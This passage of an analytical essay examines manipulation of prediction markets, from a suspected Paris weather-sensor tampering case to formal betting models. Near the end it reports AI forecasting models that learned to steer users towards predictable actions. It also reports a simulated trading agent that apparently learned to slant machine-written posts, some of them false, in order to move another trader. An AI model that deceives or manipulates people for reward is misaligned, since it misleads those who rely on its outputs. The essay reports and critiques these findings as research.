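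Because the contracts used the daily high, a few minutes of false readings were enough to change the result, and no later reading could undo it. A contract on the average temperature would have been much harder to manipulate, since a sensor reading 5°C too high for a full hour would have raised the day's average by only about 0.2°C.

Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, noticed both spikes and told Météo-France. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Bubblemaps found no other station in the area had recorded the jump on 15 April. In DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*, Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, said that weather does not produce such spikes on its own.

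Hallali also noticed that the humidity had plunged at about the same time. A heater would have this effect, because warming air from 16.9°C to 21.9°C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter. A pocket of warm, dry air would do the same, but the neighbouring stations would probably have recorded it.

Météo-France examined the data, inspected the station, and then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. People on internet forums suggested that somebody had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. The hairdryer became the best-known detail, but it is still speculation, because investigators have not said how anyone changed the readings.

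### What the bettors won

NPR reports that a trader with the username xX25Xx staked $119 on 15 April and profited $21,398. If each contract paid $1, the trader held about 21,500 of them and had paid just over half a cent for each. That price implied about a 1 in 180 chance of winning.

The odds were so long because the temperature has usually peaked by evening. Traders therefore treat the highest reading so far as almost final and sell bets on a higher one very cheaply. Anyone able to cause a higher reading could make a very unlikely payout almost certain.

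The reports describe the winning bets differently:

| Date | Bet | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | The high would be 22°C | Won $14,000 |
| 15 April | The high would be 22°C | Won $20,000 |
| 15 April | The high would not be 18°C | Made more than $21,000 |
| 15 April | The high would be 22°C | Turned $500 into more than $3,000 |

The first two rows come from Kennedy and colleagues, the third from The Straits Times and the fourth from DL News. The second and third probably refer to the same trader. NPR reports that xX25Xx bet on a temperature above 64°F (about 18°C), which fits the third row better. A bet against 18°C would have been easier to rig than a bet on 22°C, because the trader only had to push the reading clearly above 18°C and didn't have to stop it at a particular degree.

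Jiuzhou, the trader in the last row, may simply have reacted quickly to the temperature data. Jiuzhou's $500 stake returned a little over $3,000, so the contracts cost roughly 16 cents each, about 30 times what xX25Xx paid. Jiuzhou may have bought after the temperature had begun to climb. People who watch the data closely can profit from someone else's tampering without knowing who did it.

The trading record makes xX25Xx look suspicious. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, and the trader deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. But the bet was only $119, and an innocent winner might also delete an account when strangers began calling him a cheat. Someone also wins a very unlikely bet on most days. The evidence from the weather station is much stronger, but it doesn't identify a culprit.

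Heating a sensor costs very little, so if someone did warm this one to win the bet, nearly all the cost in the break-even condition would be the expected penalty. With a 10% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to be worse than losing about $214,000 to outweigh a gain of $21,398.

That calculation leaves out the danger to other people. Hallali pointed out that pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's readings for take-offs and landings, and to choose runways. A bettor who tampered with the sensor would have put passengers at some risk to make about as much money as a small car costs. Like the managers who closed their own mills, he would have kept the profit while others bore most of the harm.

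### The investigation and the new station

The cybercrime unit of the Paris public prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, France's gambling regulator. ANJ wrote that some bets on Polymarket "appeared to be rigged" and gave the weather bets as its example. Prosecutors have not announced an arrest or a charge, and no court has found that anybody tampered with the sensor.

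Investigators in the Dortmund case learned the bomber's name from his trading account. The Paris investigators have a harder job, because ANJ found that Polymarket did not verify the identity of its French and European users. A public blockchain records Polymarket's trades, but it shows only which account won, not who owns that account. Polymarket (2026) says it is in dialogue with the cybercrime unit.

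On 19 April, four days after the second spike, Polymarket began settling its Paris contracts on data from another airport, Paris-Le Bourget. This made sense as an emergency measure, since nobody could trust the first sensor. But the new contracts still depended on one station, so someone could still manipulate them by interfering with the sensor at Le Bourget.

Using the middle reading from three stations would have helped more, because a manipulator would have had to tamper with two of them on the same evening. If the chance of being caught were 10% at each station, the overall chance would be 19% (1 − 0.9²), and he would probably need a partner. Polymarket could also stop trading at noon, before anyone knows the day's high. If the same contracts cost 20 cents at noon, the 21,500 that xX25Xx appears to have held would have cost about $4,300.

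### Changing the event itself

The suspected tampering in Paris changed only the recorded temperature. Traders can also change the event itself or pressure the person who reports it.

In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two Cleveland Guardians pitchers, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, with rigging individual pitches for gamblers. They alleged that the pitchers told gamblers in advance when they would throw a pitch outside the strike zone or at a certain speed. Both men pleaded not guilty. The gamblers allegedly placed their bets with sportsbooks, not on prediction markets, but these bets also paid out based on what one person did.

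A single pitch is easier to rig than a match. A player who agrees to lose a match has to play badly for hours, may need help from teammates and is likely to attract suspicion. Throwing one ball wide usually has little effect on the result, and honest pitchers do it many times a season. Because the player gives up very little, a gambler can cover the bribe with the winnings from a fairly small bet.

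After the charges, Major League Baseball said that sportsbooks would limit bets on individual pitches to $200. The cap works like the position limits on early prediction markets. At even odds, gamblers would need to win 25 bets of $200 to cover a $5,000 bribe. They could still spread the bets over many accounts, but this would increase the risk of discovery.

A much less serious case involved Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In October 2025 people were betting on Kalshi and Polymarket about which words Coinbase would use on its quarterly call with investors. At the end of the call, Armstrong said he had been following the market, and read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". If one of those words had not yet come up on the call, the people who had bet that it would now won.

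Armstrong later said that he had done it spontaneously, and there is no public evidence that he had money on the result. He saw that he could affect the outcome and did so, apparently with no financial incentive. The holder of a contract like this could therefore lose money because of a joke as well as fraud. If a speaker did have a bet, manipulation would be very hard to prove, because a cryptocurrency executive has good reasons to say "blockchain" anyway.

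### Changing the record

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, publishes a map of the fighting in Ukraine that journalists and governments use widely. Polymarket used it to settle contracts on whether Russia had captured particular towns. In mid-November 2025 the map briefly showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad, around the time a contract on the town was due to settle. The institute removed the change and said the edit was unauthorised.

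The institute's statement establishes that somebody altered the map without permission, but not that the person held a bet or was helping someone who did. The timing makes it natural to suspect a bet, though proving it would require evidence linking the editor to a trading account.

A contract can be easy to manipulate even when the event it covers is almost impossible to influence, if it pays out according to one organisation's account of the event. No trader could plausibly decide who wins a months-long battle for a town, but changing the colour of a few streets on the map used to settle the contract takes minutes. The false entry has to remain only until the contract settles.

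Other financial agreements have the same weakness. Hallali's company certifies data for parametric insurance, which pays when a measurement reaches a stated level, without requiring the customer to prove a loss. A farmer whose policy pays if rainfall is below 20 millimetres has a reason to cover the rain gauge. But the insurer knows who the farmer is and can inspect the gauge before paying.

### Pressing the reporter

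Many contracts on wars and politics are settled using news reports. Suppose a contract pays if a missile hits a country on a certain day, but not if air defences intercept it. If a reporter writes that a missile landed in open ground, traders who bet against a hit stand to lose money, so they have a reason to make him change the report to say that only fragments fell.

According to The Straits Times, an Israeli journalist said that Polymarket users had tried to make him change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. He has also said that some of them threatened him. No court has ruled on his account.

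A reporter is in a worse position than a company executive or an athlete, because he may not know that the contract exists and never agreed to settle it. He can't avoid the pressure by declining to bet. His ordinary work also becomes harder. If he finds a real mistake in the story, the traders who lose will suspect that somebody paid or frightened him, whether he corrects it or not.

### The soldier who bet on Maduro's capture

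In most of the well-known prediction-market scandals, traders are accused of knowing a secret rather than interfering with the event. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in January 2026, prosecutors charged a US soldier who had bet on the capture. He allegedly turned $33,000 into more than $400,000 (Tupikova 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*).

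He is accused of using secret information, not of causing the capture to win the bet. The operation would presumably have gone ahead even if he had never opened an account. If the allegation is true, he profited because he knew that eight cents was too low a price, like an investor who buys shares before a takeover becomes public.

A large purchase could still have revealed the raid and endangered the soldiers. A participant who has bet on an operation also has a private reason to want it to proceed, even if his commanders ought to call it off.

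Trading records alone may not distinguish a manipulator from a careful researcher. NPR mentions people who stood outside the Super Bowl stadium to time the national anthem, presumably during a rehearsal. Those people, a sound engineer who heard the rehearsal indoors, and the singer might all buy the same contract on the same afternoon. The people outside could not control the anthem's length, the engineer might have been using confidential information, and the singer could hold the last note to win a bet on a long anthem.

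### Which contracts are easiest to influence

Contracts are easiest to manipulate when they depend on one person's choice, one instrument or one source, because the manipulator has only one thing to change and few people to persuade. A national election is much harder to influence because thousands of officials count millions of votes while rival parties watch.

Several other features help a manipulator:

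- The result depends on a brief moment, such as a daily high or one pitch.
- The act looks normal, as a wide pitch does.
- Trading continues until the outcome is nearly certain, so that opposing bets become very cheap.
- The contract pays before anyone can check the result.

The right protection depends on whether the manipulator changes the event or the record of it. Additional thermometers would have exposed a false reading in Paris, but additional cameras would not help with a rigged pitch, because the pitcher really does throw the ball wide. To protect the event, an exchange has to keep out people who can control it, limit the size of bets or decline to list the contract. It can protect the record by combining several sources and waiting a day or two before paying. Waiting also helps protect reporters, as does relying on several news organisations, since bettors then have less to gain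 from threatening any one of them.

These protections have drawbacks. They can delay payouts, which traders want quickly, and two sources may disagree. An exchange can't easily enforce a ban on betting by people with influence over the event if it doesn't know who its customers are, and an athlete can ask a cousin to place the bet.

### Rules in the United States and France

US law forbids regulated exchanges from listing contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation. It also lets the CFTC, the derivatives regulator, prohibit contracts on terrorism, assassination and war if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The CFTC could clearly use that power to prohibit a contract that paid if somebody attacked a football team's bus.

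The staff advisory about contracts that depend on one person or a small group applied the first of these rules to prediction markets. In June 2026 the CFTC went further and issued draft rules, which Open's *Stangata su Polymarket, anche la Francia blocca la piattaforma di scommesse* (2026) describes as strict. They do not bind exchanges until the CFTC adopts a final version.

US rules might not have prevented the Paris bets. NPR notes that they took place on Polymarket's unregulated overseas exchange, which Americans can reach only by disguising their location. Strict US rules could push the contracts that are easiest to manipulate onto exchanges like this one, where manipulators are also harder to identify.

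Polymarket blocked trading from France in November 2024, but ANJ says users got round the block. On 16 July 2026 ANJ ordered French internet providers to block the website. The order rests mainly on the law against promoting unlicensed gambling, though it mentions the suspected tampering among other concerns. Open reports that more than 30 countries have banned the platform. A national block reduces the number of local customers, but it can't protect a French sensor from a bettor who trades from another country.

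### The platforms' changes and defence

After the soldier's arrest, Polymarket said it was increasing its internal monitoring, according to ABC News' *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026). By August, it had referred dozens of its traders to the US Justice Department, Tupikova reports. A referral is a request for prosecutors to look into a trader, not a finding that the trader broke the law.

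Monitoring should work best against large bets on secret information. A $119 stake would be easy to miss among the roughly $1.4 million that traders bet on the two Paris contracts. A system that compared each bet with the same trader's earlier ones might have flagged it, since it was 20 times that trader's usual bet. Betting on each contract was also more than double the normal volume for Paris that month, which could have prompted Polymarket to check the reading before it paid.

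In its reply to the French ban, Polymarket said that it "holds no position in any market and does not profit from any outcome". Its customers trade with one another, whereas a bookmaker sets the odds and bets against them. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that the company rigs results itself, but it does little to address the charge that customers can rig them. The company also has a financial interest in how much people trade. Open, citing Reuters, puts its revenue at well over $1 billion a year, and Polymarket would lose some of that business if it dropped every fragile contract. In August it filed a petition in France to overturn the ban.

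Polymarket's broader defence is that prediction markets "help source truth", because traders with good information move prices towards the right probability. This is probably true of some markets, and people who are not betting can use the prices too. But a contract's price estimates how the contract will settle. On the evening of 15 April, a trader who had seen the sensor's data would have been right to bet on 22°C. Such bets would have made the price an excellent forecast of the payout but a misleading guide to how warm Paris had been.

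## Models of betting when a trader can affect the result

In some mathematical models of betting, the bettors also help decide the result. We can use these models to calculate who gains from influencing the outcome and how much information the price still contains.

### How a market scoring rule pays

A market scoring rule lets people trade with an automatic market maker instead of with each other. A sponsor funds the market maker, which always quotes a price and lets anyone change it. *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (2017) credits the economist Robin Hanson with the idea of building such a market from a proper scoring rule, a formula that pays forecasters the most on average when they report what they believe.

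The quadratic rule gives a price p the score −(v − p)², where v is the value the contract finally pays. A trader who moves the price from p₀ to p₁ receives the new price's score minus the old one's:

profit = (v − p₀)² − (v − p₁)²

A trader makes money if she moves the price closer to v and loses money if she moves it away. The sponsor's total loss depends only on the first and last prices, so if the price starts at 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most 0.25, however many people trade.

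The same formula can be rearranged:

profit = 2(p₁ − p₀) · v − (p₁² − p₀²)

The first term is the payoff from holding 2(p₁ − p₀) contracts, and the second is their cost. Moving the price from 0.5 to 0.75 is therefore the same as buying half a contract for 0.3125. A forecaster paid under this rule holds a position like any other trader, so she gains if she can raise v after trading.

### Trade first, vote second

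*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* uses this rule in a game for two players, Alice and Bob. Chakraborty and Das later analyzed the game more fully in *Trading On A Rigged Game*. It resembles experiments they had run in which students bet on the ratings that students gave their course instructors.

Alice and Bob each receive a private signal, 0 or 1, about the instructor. Alice trades first and Bob second. Then both vote 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average vote, v, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1.

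Suppose the price starts at 0.5 and Alice raises it. Her position now gains from a higher v, so she votes 1 whatever her signal was. Bob can work this out from the price. He can then either vote 1 too and push the price to 1, or vote 0, which makes the average vote 0.5, and push the price back to 0.5.

If Alice moves the price to 0.75 and both vote 1, she earns 0.5² − 0.25² = 0.1875, and Bob earns 0.25² = 0.0625 for moving it the rest of the way. If Bob votes against her, he also earns 0.25² = 0.0625, and Alice loses that amount. Other prices tip Bob one way or the other:

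| Alice's price | If Bob agrees | If Bob opposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Alice 0.09, Bob 0.16 | Alice −0.01, Bob 0.01 |
| 0.75 | Alice 0.1875, Bob 0.0625 | Alice −0.0625, Bob 0.0625 |
| 0.9 | Alice 0.24, Bob 0.01 | Alice −0.16, Bob 0.16 |

Bob prefers to agree when (1 − p)² is greater than (p − 0.5)², which means when p is below 0.75. Alice wants to raise the price as high as she can while Bob still prefers to agree, so she stops at 0.75, or slightly below it to break the tie. Together they gain 0.25, the most the sponsor can lose, and Alice gets three-quarters of it. They could do the same in the other direction, with Alice lowering the price to 0.25 and both voting 0. The threshold depends on the scoring rule, and is 0.8 under the commonly used logarithmic rule.

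Chakraborty and Das call this equilibrium collusive, although the players never have to speak to each other. The final price of 1 predicts the vote perfectly, but it gives very little information about the instructor, since both players might have received a signal of 0.

### When Bob may not trade

Alice can't be sure that Bob will trade. If he doesn't, he has no position to protect, and the model assumes that he votes according to his signal. Let π be the probability that he doesn't trade, and suppose Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that his honest vote would be 1.

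She can still set the price at 0.75, so that Bob will join her if he trades. Her average profit is then 0.1875 − 0.0625π. Or she can set the price at the average vote she expects, (1 + 0.75π) ÷ 2. When π is high, this price is above 0.75, so Bob will oppose her if he trades. Her average profit is then (0.375π)².

| Chance that Bob stays away | Profit from the collusive price | Profit from the informative price |
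|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.131 | 0.114 |
| 98% | 0.126 | 0.135 |

Alice does equally well with either price when π is about 95.4%. Above that, she does better with the informative price, which equals her true expectation of the result, so other people can usually work out her private signal from it. Below that, the price is always 0.75 or 0.25 and reveals only which way she thought Bob leaned. Even in the informative equilibrium, she votes to suit her position rather than her signal.

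If there is even a 5% chance that Bob will trade, Alice chooses the collusive price. The result is discouraging, but it comes from a game in which each player controls half the outcome and voting is free. Chakraborty and Das expect much weaker incentives when each person has only a small effect, as in a large election.

The model also assumes that Bob loses nothing by voting dishonestly. Suppose we multiply all the payoffs by $1,000, and a dishonest vote would cost Bob $100 in guilt or lost reputation. If his signal is 0, he will join Alice only if she stops at 0.65, where agreeing earns him $122.50 and opposing her earns him $22.50. If dishonesty costs him $250 or more, she can't win him over at any price above 0.5. Collusion in this model therefore depends on large stakes or on people who don't much mind misreporting what they think.

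### Rival bettors in a company

Alice and Bob can cooperate because the sponsor pays them both, whereas people who bet against each other want opposite outcomes. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) studies employees who bet on whether their company will finish a project on time and can also help or hinder the project.

In the model, helping costs as much as hindering, and each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. Some of the two sides' effort cancels out and is wasted.

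Opposing traders' efforts to change the result usually don't fully cancel. With two equally cautious traders, each keeps working until the cost of a little more effort is proportional to the gap between their own estimate and the market price. Suppose an optimist puts a project's chance of success at 40% and a pessimist puts it at 10%. The model's price is about 21%, so the optimist is 19 points away from it and the pessimist 11. If costs rise with the square of effort, the optimist works about 1.6 times as hard for the project as the pessimist works against it, and the project becomes somewhat more likely to succeed.

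When the price is above 50%, the pessimist works harder. A company that opens a market on a project most people expect to succeed may therefore make the project less likely to succeed. In this two-trader case, the net effect always moves the chance of success towards 50% but never past it.

Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that traders take the price as given, which they admit may be unrealistic. They also assume a particular kind of risk aversion, and say that without it the price might not reliably estimate the probability. They leave it to later researchers to measure how much employees actually affect the results they bet on.

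### Betting on an unlikely event and then causing it

Under the quadratic rule, a trader who can decide the result v, and who moves the price from p₀ all the way to v, earns (v − p₀)². If an event is priced at 5%, causing it and betting on it earns 0.95² = 0.9025. That is 361 times as much as the trader would earn by preventing it and betting against it, which is 0.05² = 0.0025.

*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* calls this problem "markets for entropy" (entropy measures unpredictability). The name comes from a discussion of a short story in which a character suggests that someone could profit by flooding the streets with jelly beans.

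A forecaster's incentive to influence events depends on how it is paid. A forecaster paid only for accuracy, with no comparison to an earlier price, does better when events are predictable. A trader is paid for improving on the current price, so it profits most from correctly betting on an event that nobody else expected.

The formula leaves out the cost of acting and the chance of punishment. *Market Sabotage is Rare* argues that people almost never sabotage companies to profit from their shares. It cites a system administrator who bought puts on the brokerage PaineWebber and planted destructive code in its computers in 2002, but lost money and was caught. Because prediction markets usually involve less money than stock markets, the paper predicts a serious risk only where an event is much easier to influence than a company's share price. A temperature reading from a single unguarded thermometer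 is such an event.

### Does the price settle at 50%?

Some defenders of prediction markets argue online that manipulation does little harm to forecasts if traders expect it. Suppose a trader completely controls whether an event happens. If the contract costs 30 cents, he will buy it and cause the event. If it costs 70 cents, he will bet against the event and prevent it. Other traders know this, so the price settles near 50 cents, where he gains equally either way. He then causes the event about half the time, so the market's 50% forecast is calibrated.

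We can test this by dropping the assumption of complete control. Suppose he can raise the event's probability to H at a cost of c₁, or lower it to L at a cost of c₂, and can hold N contracts on either side. He gains equally from both when N(H − p) − c₁ = N(p − L) − c₂. This gives

p = (H + L) ÷ 2 − (c₁ − c₂) ÷ 2N

At a higher price he would always choose L, so other traders would sell. At a lower price he would always choose H, so they would buy.

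If the trader has complete control over the event, and causing it costs the same as preventing it, the price is 50%. If causing it costs $3,000, preventing it costs nothing and the trader can hold 10,000 contracts, the price is 35%. If the trader can hold more contracts, the cost matters less and the price moves back towards 50%.

A trader with only partial control over the result can move the price away from 50%. Suppose a goalkeeper's team has a 50% chance of winning, and he can lower it to 10% by playing badly but can't raise it. Ignoring costs, the price settles at 30%, midway between 10% and 50%. Ottaviani and Sørensen find a push towards 50% partly because they assume that raising the chance of an outcome costs the same as lowering it.

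The argument also requires the manipulator to keep his plan secret. Alice and Bob start at 50% and end at 0 or 1 because Bob can tell what Alice will do. If other traders could see which side the manipulator was buying, they would move the price against him until he had nothing to gain. He needs people who trade for other reasons, and his profit comes from their losses. In a model of contracts settled on an asset's price, Dai and colleagues find that manipulation lowers ordinary traders' expected payout, even if they bet evenly on both sides.

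Calibration requires the other traders to estimate the manipulator's influence correctly. They might learn to do this over hundreds of similar contracts, but not from a single one. Traders are also slow to correct simpler distortions. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports an experiment in which random bets placed across 817 markets still had a detectable effect on prices 60 days later. According to *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, traders can often allow for someone's outside interest in the price if they know about it, but not if the interest is large and they are unsure of it.

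Even a calibrated price may be of little use. Suppose factory fires of a certain kind happen 2% of the time and the contract costs two cents. A manipulator then enters the market, the price rises to 50 cents, and fires happen half the time. The price is still calibrated, but it forecasts no better than a coin toss, and there are 25 times as many fires. I think this is the main weakness of the argument, since most people who worry about manipulation worry about the fires.

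### Paying people not to cause harm

Nechepurenko points out that rules against moving a contract's price do not necessarily reduce the incentive to bribe someone involved in the event. To reduce that incentive, a sponsor has to change what a forecaster gains from the outcome itself.

Suppose a company pays an employee $1,000 × [1 − (v − p)²] for her forecast p of whether a product will ship on time, where v is 1 if it does and 0 if not. If she believes the chance is 40% and forecasts 40%, she expects to earn $760. If she sabotages the product and forecasts 0, she earns $1,000. Now the company adds a $1,000 bonus for everyone if the product ships on time. An honest forecast of 40% then earns her $1,160 on average, while sabotage still earns $1,000. With this bonus, lowering the chance of success always reduces her expected pay. She still has a reason to forecast honestly, because the bonus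 doesn't depend on her forecast.

However, the company has to pay the bonus to every employee who could sabotage the product. If there are 100 such employees, it pays $100,000 in bonuses when the launch succeeds. A market scoring rule with the same stakes, starting at 0.5, would cost it at most $250.

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) show that a scheme that never rewards harmful acts can cost the sponsor more than an ordinary one. In the worst case, the ratio of the two costs grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. They find a similar result when the sponsor's preferences are uncertain or when forecasters can take only certain actions.

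A bonus also can't offset bets that the sponsor doesn't know about. An employee who has bought enough puts on the company's shares may still gain from a failed launch.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Forecasters can also influence an outcome by misleading the person who asked for the forecast. Suppose a manager wants to choose the more likely to succeed of two plans, where plan A has a 50% chance and plan B a 25% chance. A forecaster who knows these chances and tells the truth about plan A has an expected quadratic score of −0.25, because a 50% event is hard to predict. If she falsely says that plan A has a 20% chance, the manager picks plan B and doesn't discover the lie, because nobody tries plan A. The forecaster's expected score rises to −0.1875.

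Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes paying two or more forecasters according to how much better each one does than the others. For two forecasters who give probabilities p₁ and p₂ when the true probability is q, the first one's expected score is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

The difficulty of predicting the chosen plan affects both forecasters equally, so it cancels out. If both know the truth and report it, each has an expected score of zero whichever plan the manager chooses, and neither gains by steering the manager towards the more predictable plan.

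The manager judges each plan by its most favourable forecast. If one forecaster falsely says that plan A has a 20% chance, the manager still chooses it because the other forecaster honestly says 50%, and the first forecaster's expected score is −0.09. If she instead claims that plan B has a 60% chance, the manager chooses plan B, and her expected score is −0.1225.

Hudson proves that honest forecasts are an equilibrium and that the best plan is chosen in every equilibrium. The sponsor doesn't have to say which outcomes it wants, as it would with a bonus for success. Hudson also shows that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only competitive scoring of this kind has these properties.

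Hudson trained AI models to predict outcomes in a small simulation with eight possible actions. Models trained without competition learned to steer the user towards predictable actions. Their forecasts for the chosen action improved, but their forecasts overall got worse and the user's benefit levelled off early. Models trained to compete kept improving on both measures, and competition also reduced steering in models that had already learned it.

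The proof assumes the forecasters have the same information. Suppose the first forecaster knows the true chances, but her rival believes that plan A has a 40% chance and plan B 45%. If she tells the truth about both, the manager chooses plan A, and she scores 0.1² = 0.01. If she says 40% for plan A, the manager chooses plan B because of her rival's mistake, and she scores 0.2² = 0.04. She gains by hiding what she knows about the better plan. Hudson's models did not start giving dishonest forecasts when their forecasts differed slightly, but Hudson lists unequal information as a problem for further research.

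### Why betting markets don't cancel the incentive

Traders in a betting market have an interest in the outcome even though the market is zero-sum, ignoring fees. Someone who holds 10,000 contracts that each pay $1 gains $10,000 if the event happens, and she doesn't want it any less because other traders lose the same amount.

Hudson's scheme removes this interest because two forecasters who agree have no position against each other. Once the result v is known, the first forecaster's score is

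2(p₁ − p₂) · v − (p₁² − p₂²)

This is the trading formula with the rival's forecast in place of the old price. If the forecasts are equal, the score is zero whatever happens. If one forecaster says 60% and the other says 40%, the first in effect holds 0.4 of a contract and gains if the event happens. In an ordinary market, people trade largely because they disagree, so most end up with positions.

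The scheme also doesn't stop someone who plans to cause the event herself. Suppose both forecasters think a factory has a 20% chance of closing this year, and then one of them secretly decides to close it. She forecasts 95%, her rival honestly forecasts 20%, and after the closure she scores 0.8² − 0.05² = 0.6375. Her rival doesn't know about her plan, so the assumption of equal knowledge fails when someone intends to manipulate the outcome.

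## A simulated trading agent that was given a social media account

The traders in these models know from the start that they can affect the result, but an AI trader might have to discover this. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) tested whether a program could learn to profit from what it posted online. The program traded shares in a simulated market and set the tone of posts that another simulated trader read. Its average profit was about 50% higher when it could post, and Byrd concluded that it had learned to manipulate the other trader without being told to.

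### The market and the feed

Byrd, a computer scientist at Bowdoin College, used Nasdaq orders recorded over five trading days for eight stocks, including Apple and Tesla, and one exchange-traded fund. A simulated exchange replayed the orders in sequence and kept an order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted.

In an ordinary replay backtest, a program trades against recorded market history without changing it. In this simulation, the program's orders entered the order book and traded with the recorded ones, so they could move the price. But the recorded traders could not react, because the exchange replayed their original orders whatever happened in the simulation. Byrd therefore had to add somebody who could react in order to study persuasion.

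He built a second trader that bought and sold according to the mood of a social media feed. He kept the feed offline so the experiment would not mislead real investors. To fill it, he randomly picked 100 recorded orders a minute and gave each one, with the ten orders before it, to Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta. The model wrote more than 500,000 posts in the voices of excitable analysts and day traders.

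About once a minute, the second trader took a random sample of recent posts. Another language model labelled each post positive, neutral or negative, with a confidence score. The trader added up the scores for each label and followed the label with the highest total. For example, two positive posts scored 0.9 and 0.6 would total 1.5 and outweigh one negative post scored 0.95, so the trader would expect the price to rise. It ignored who had written each post and did not learn from its losses.

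### What the learning agent could see and do

The main program was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and comes to favour those that earned more reward. It acted about every 30 seconds. Its inputs included its own holdings, its open orders and recent snapshots of the order book, but not the feed or the other trader's holdings.

Each time, the agent produced two numbers. The first was how many shares to buy or sell on the exchange, where the agent could hold or sell short at most 1,000 shares. The second, between −1 and 1, set the tone of a post. Software turned this number into words, such as "extremely negative" for −1, and passed them to Llama 3.2 with a list of recent orders and instructions to write as an opinionated stock analyst.

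The agent's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value since its last action. The reward did not depend on whether a post was true, and the agent had no information about what either number meant.

### How an agent could learn to slant its posts

At first the agent's choices are close to random. Suppose it holds 1,000 shares and happens to set the second number to 0.9. Llama writes an enthusiastic post, the other trader reads it and buys, and the price rises by two cents, adding $20 to the value of the agent's portfolio. Another time, the agent holds the same shares, sets the number to −0.9 and loses $20.

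The training method, TD3, uses two neural networks to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. A third network chooses the actions, and training adjusts it towards actions with high estimates. The method discounts later rewards by 1% per action, so a gain that arrives a minute after a post still counts for about 98% of its value. If enthusiastic posts usually precede gains when the agent holds shares, it will learn to post enthusiastically when it holds them and, by the same process, gloomily when it has sold short.

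This process does not require the agent to intend to deceive or to have any idea that readers exist. The agent chose only the tone, and the language model supplied the details. One post claimed that somebody had sold 10,000 shares within minutes, which Byrd notes had not happened. It also accused other traders of trying to "pump and dump".

### Profits with and without posts

Byrd first tested the two traders separately, then together without the agent's posts, and finally together with its posts in the feed. The table gives the average profit from one hour of trading, across the nine securities:

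| Test | Learning agent | Trader that read the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Each trading alone | $518 | $11 |
| Together, agent not posting | $533 | −$17 |
| Together, agent posting | $803 | −$20 |

(The text of the paper gives $532.87 for the agent trading alone, but its results for the nine securities show that this is the average for the second test.)

Posting therefore came with an extra $270 in profit, an increase of about 50%. The agent's average profit rose for seven of the nine securities and fell for Google and Palantir. The other trader's average loss grew by 14%, but this was only $2.45.

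These profits are weak evidence of how the agent would do on a new day, because it had practised on each hour five times before Byrd measured its profit on that hour. When he tested the agent alone on a later half-hour, its average profit was only $20. He did not report results on unfamiliar data for the two tests with both traders, so it is unknown whether posting would still increase the agent's profit there.

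### How strong the evidence is

Byrd infers that the agent slanted its posts from the fact that it made more money. He does not report how the posts related to the agent's holdings, or how far prices moved after a post. The most direct evidence of manipulation would be a record showing that the agent praised shares when it owned them and criticised them when it was short.

That inference is shaky because the profits varied widely. With posting, the agent's result for Tesla ranged from a loss of $3,671 to a gain of $6,789. Byrd ran 180 trials of each joint test, or 20 per security if he divided them evenly. If the trials were independent, the $270 difference would have a standard error of about $200, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Comparing the same security on the same day in both tests might give a clearer answer, but he doesn't report that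 comparison or any other significance test. The agent's median profit did rise for eight of the nine securities, which supports his inference.

It is also unclear how the agent could have had much influence. It wrote about two posts a minute, while the feed already received about 100. Unless the software gave the agent's posts priority, they would have made up about 2% of the posts the other trader might read. The paper does not report how large each sample was or whether every sample included the agent's posts.

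Trading in the simulation was zero-sum, so if the other trader, which read the posts, lost only $2.45 more, nearly all of the agent's extra $270 must have come from the recorded orders. This could happen if the other trader's buying let the agent sell to recorded buyers at a higher price. A difference of less than a quarter of a cent per share would be enough, since $270 over 120 actions is $2.25 per action on a full position of 1,000 shares. But the other trader did slightly better with the posts in five of the nine securities, and its extra average loss came from Amazon.

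A useful control would be an agent whose posts had a random tone. If its profits rose just as much, the slant could not be the cause of the first agent's higher profits. Without that control, the experiment makes it plausible that a trading program could learn to slant its posts, but it is only weak evidence that this one did.

### What the designer supplied

Even if we accept Byrd's conclusion, the experiment's setup gave the agent a lot of help. Its reward depended on the price, and it already had an account and an audience that traded based on the tone of its posts. In the tests with posting, it posted after every action, so it never had to decide whether to post. To discover the scheme, it only had to find which settings of one number were profitable.

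Jonathan Lebed, the teenager who posted about stocks on Yahoo's boards, had to connect his brokerage account with an unrelated website. A trading program that can only send orders cannot do that, however strong its incentive. The experiment tests whether an agent will use a route its designer has built, but not whether it would look for another one.

The simulated reader was also unusually easy to fool because it trusted every post throughout. In the model Mitts used, investors grow less willing to believe an author whose warnings prove wrong. Byrd suggests replacing the reader with a second learning agent, which might start to ignore the feed once it contained enough manipulation.

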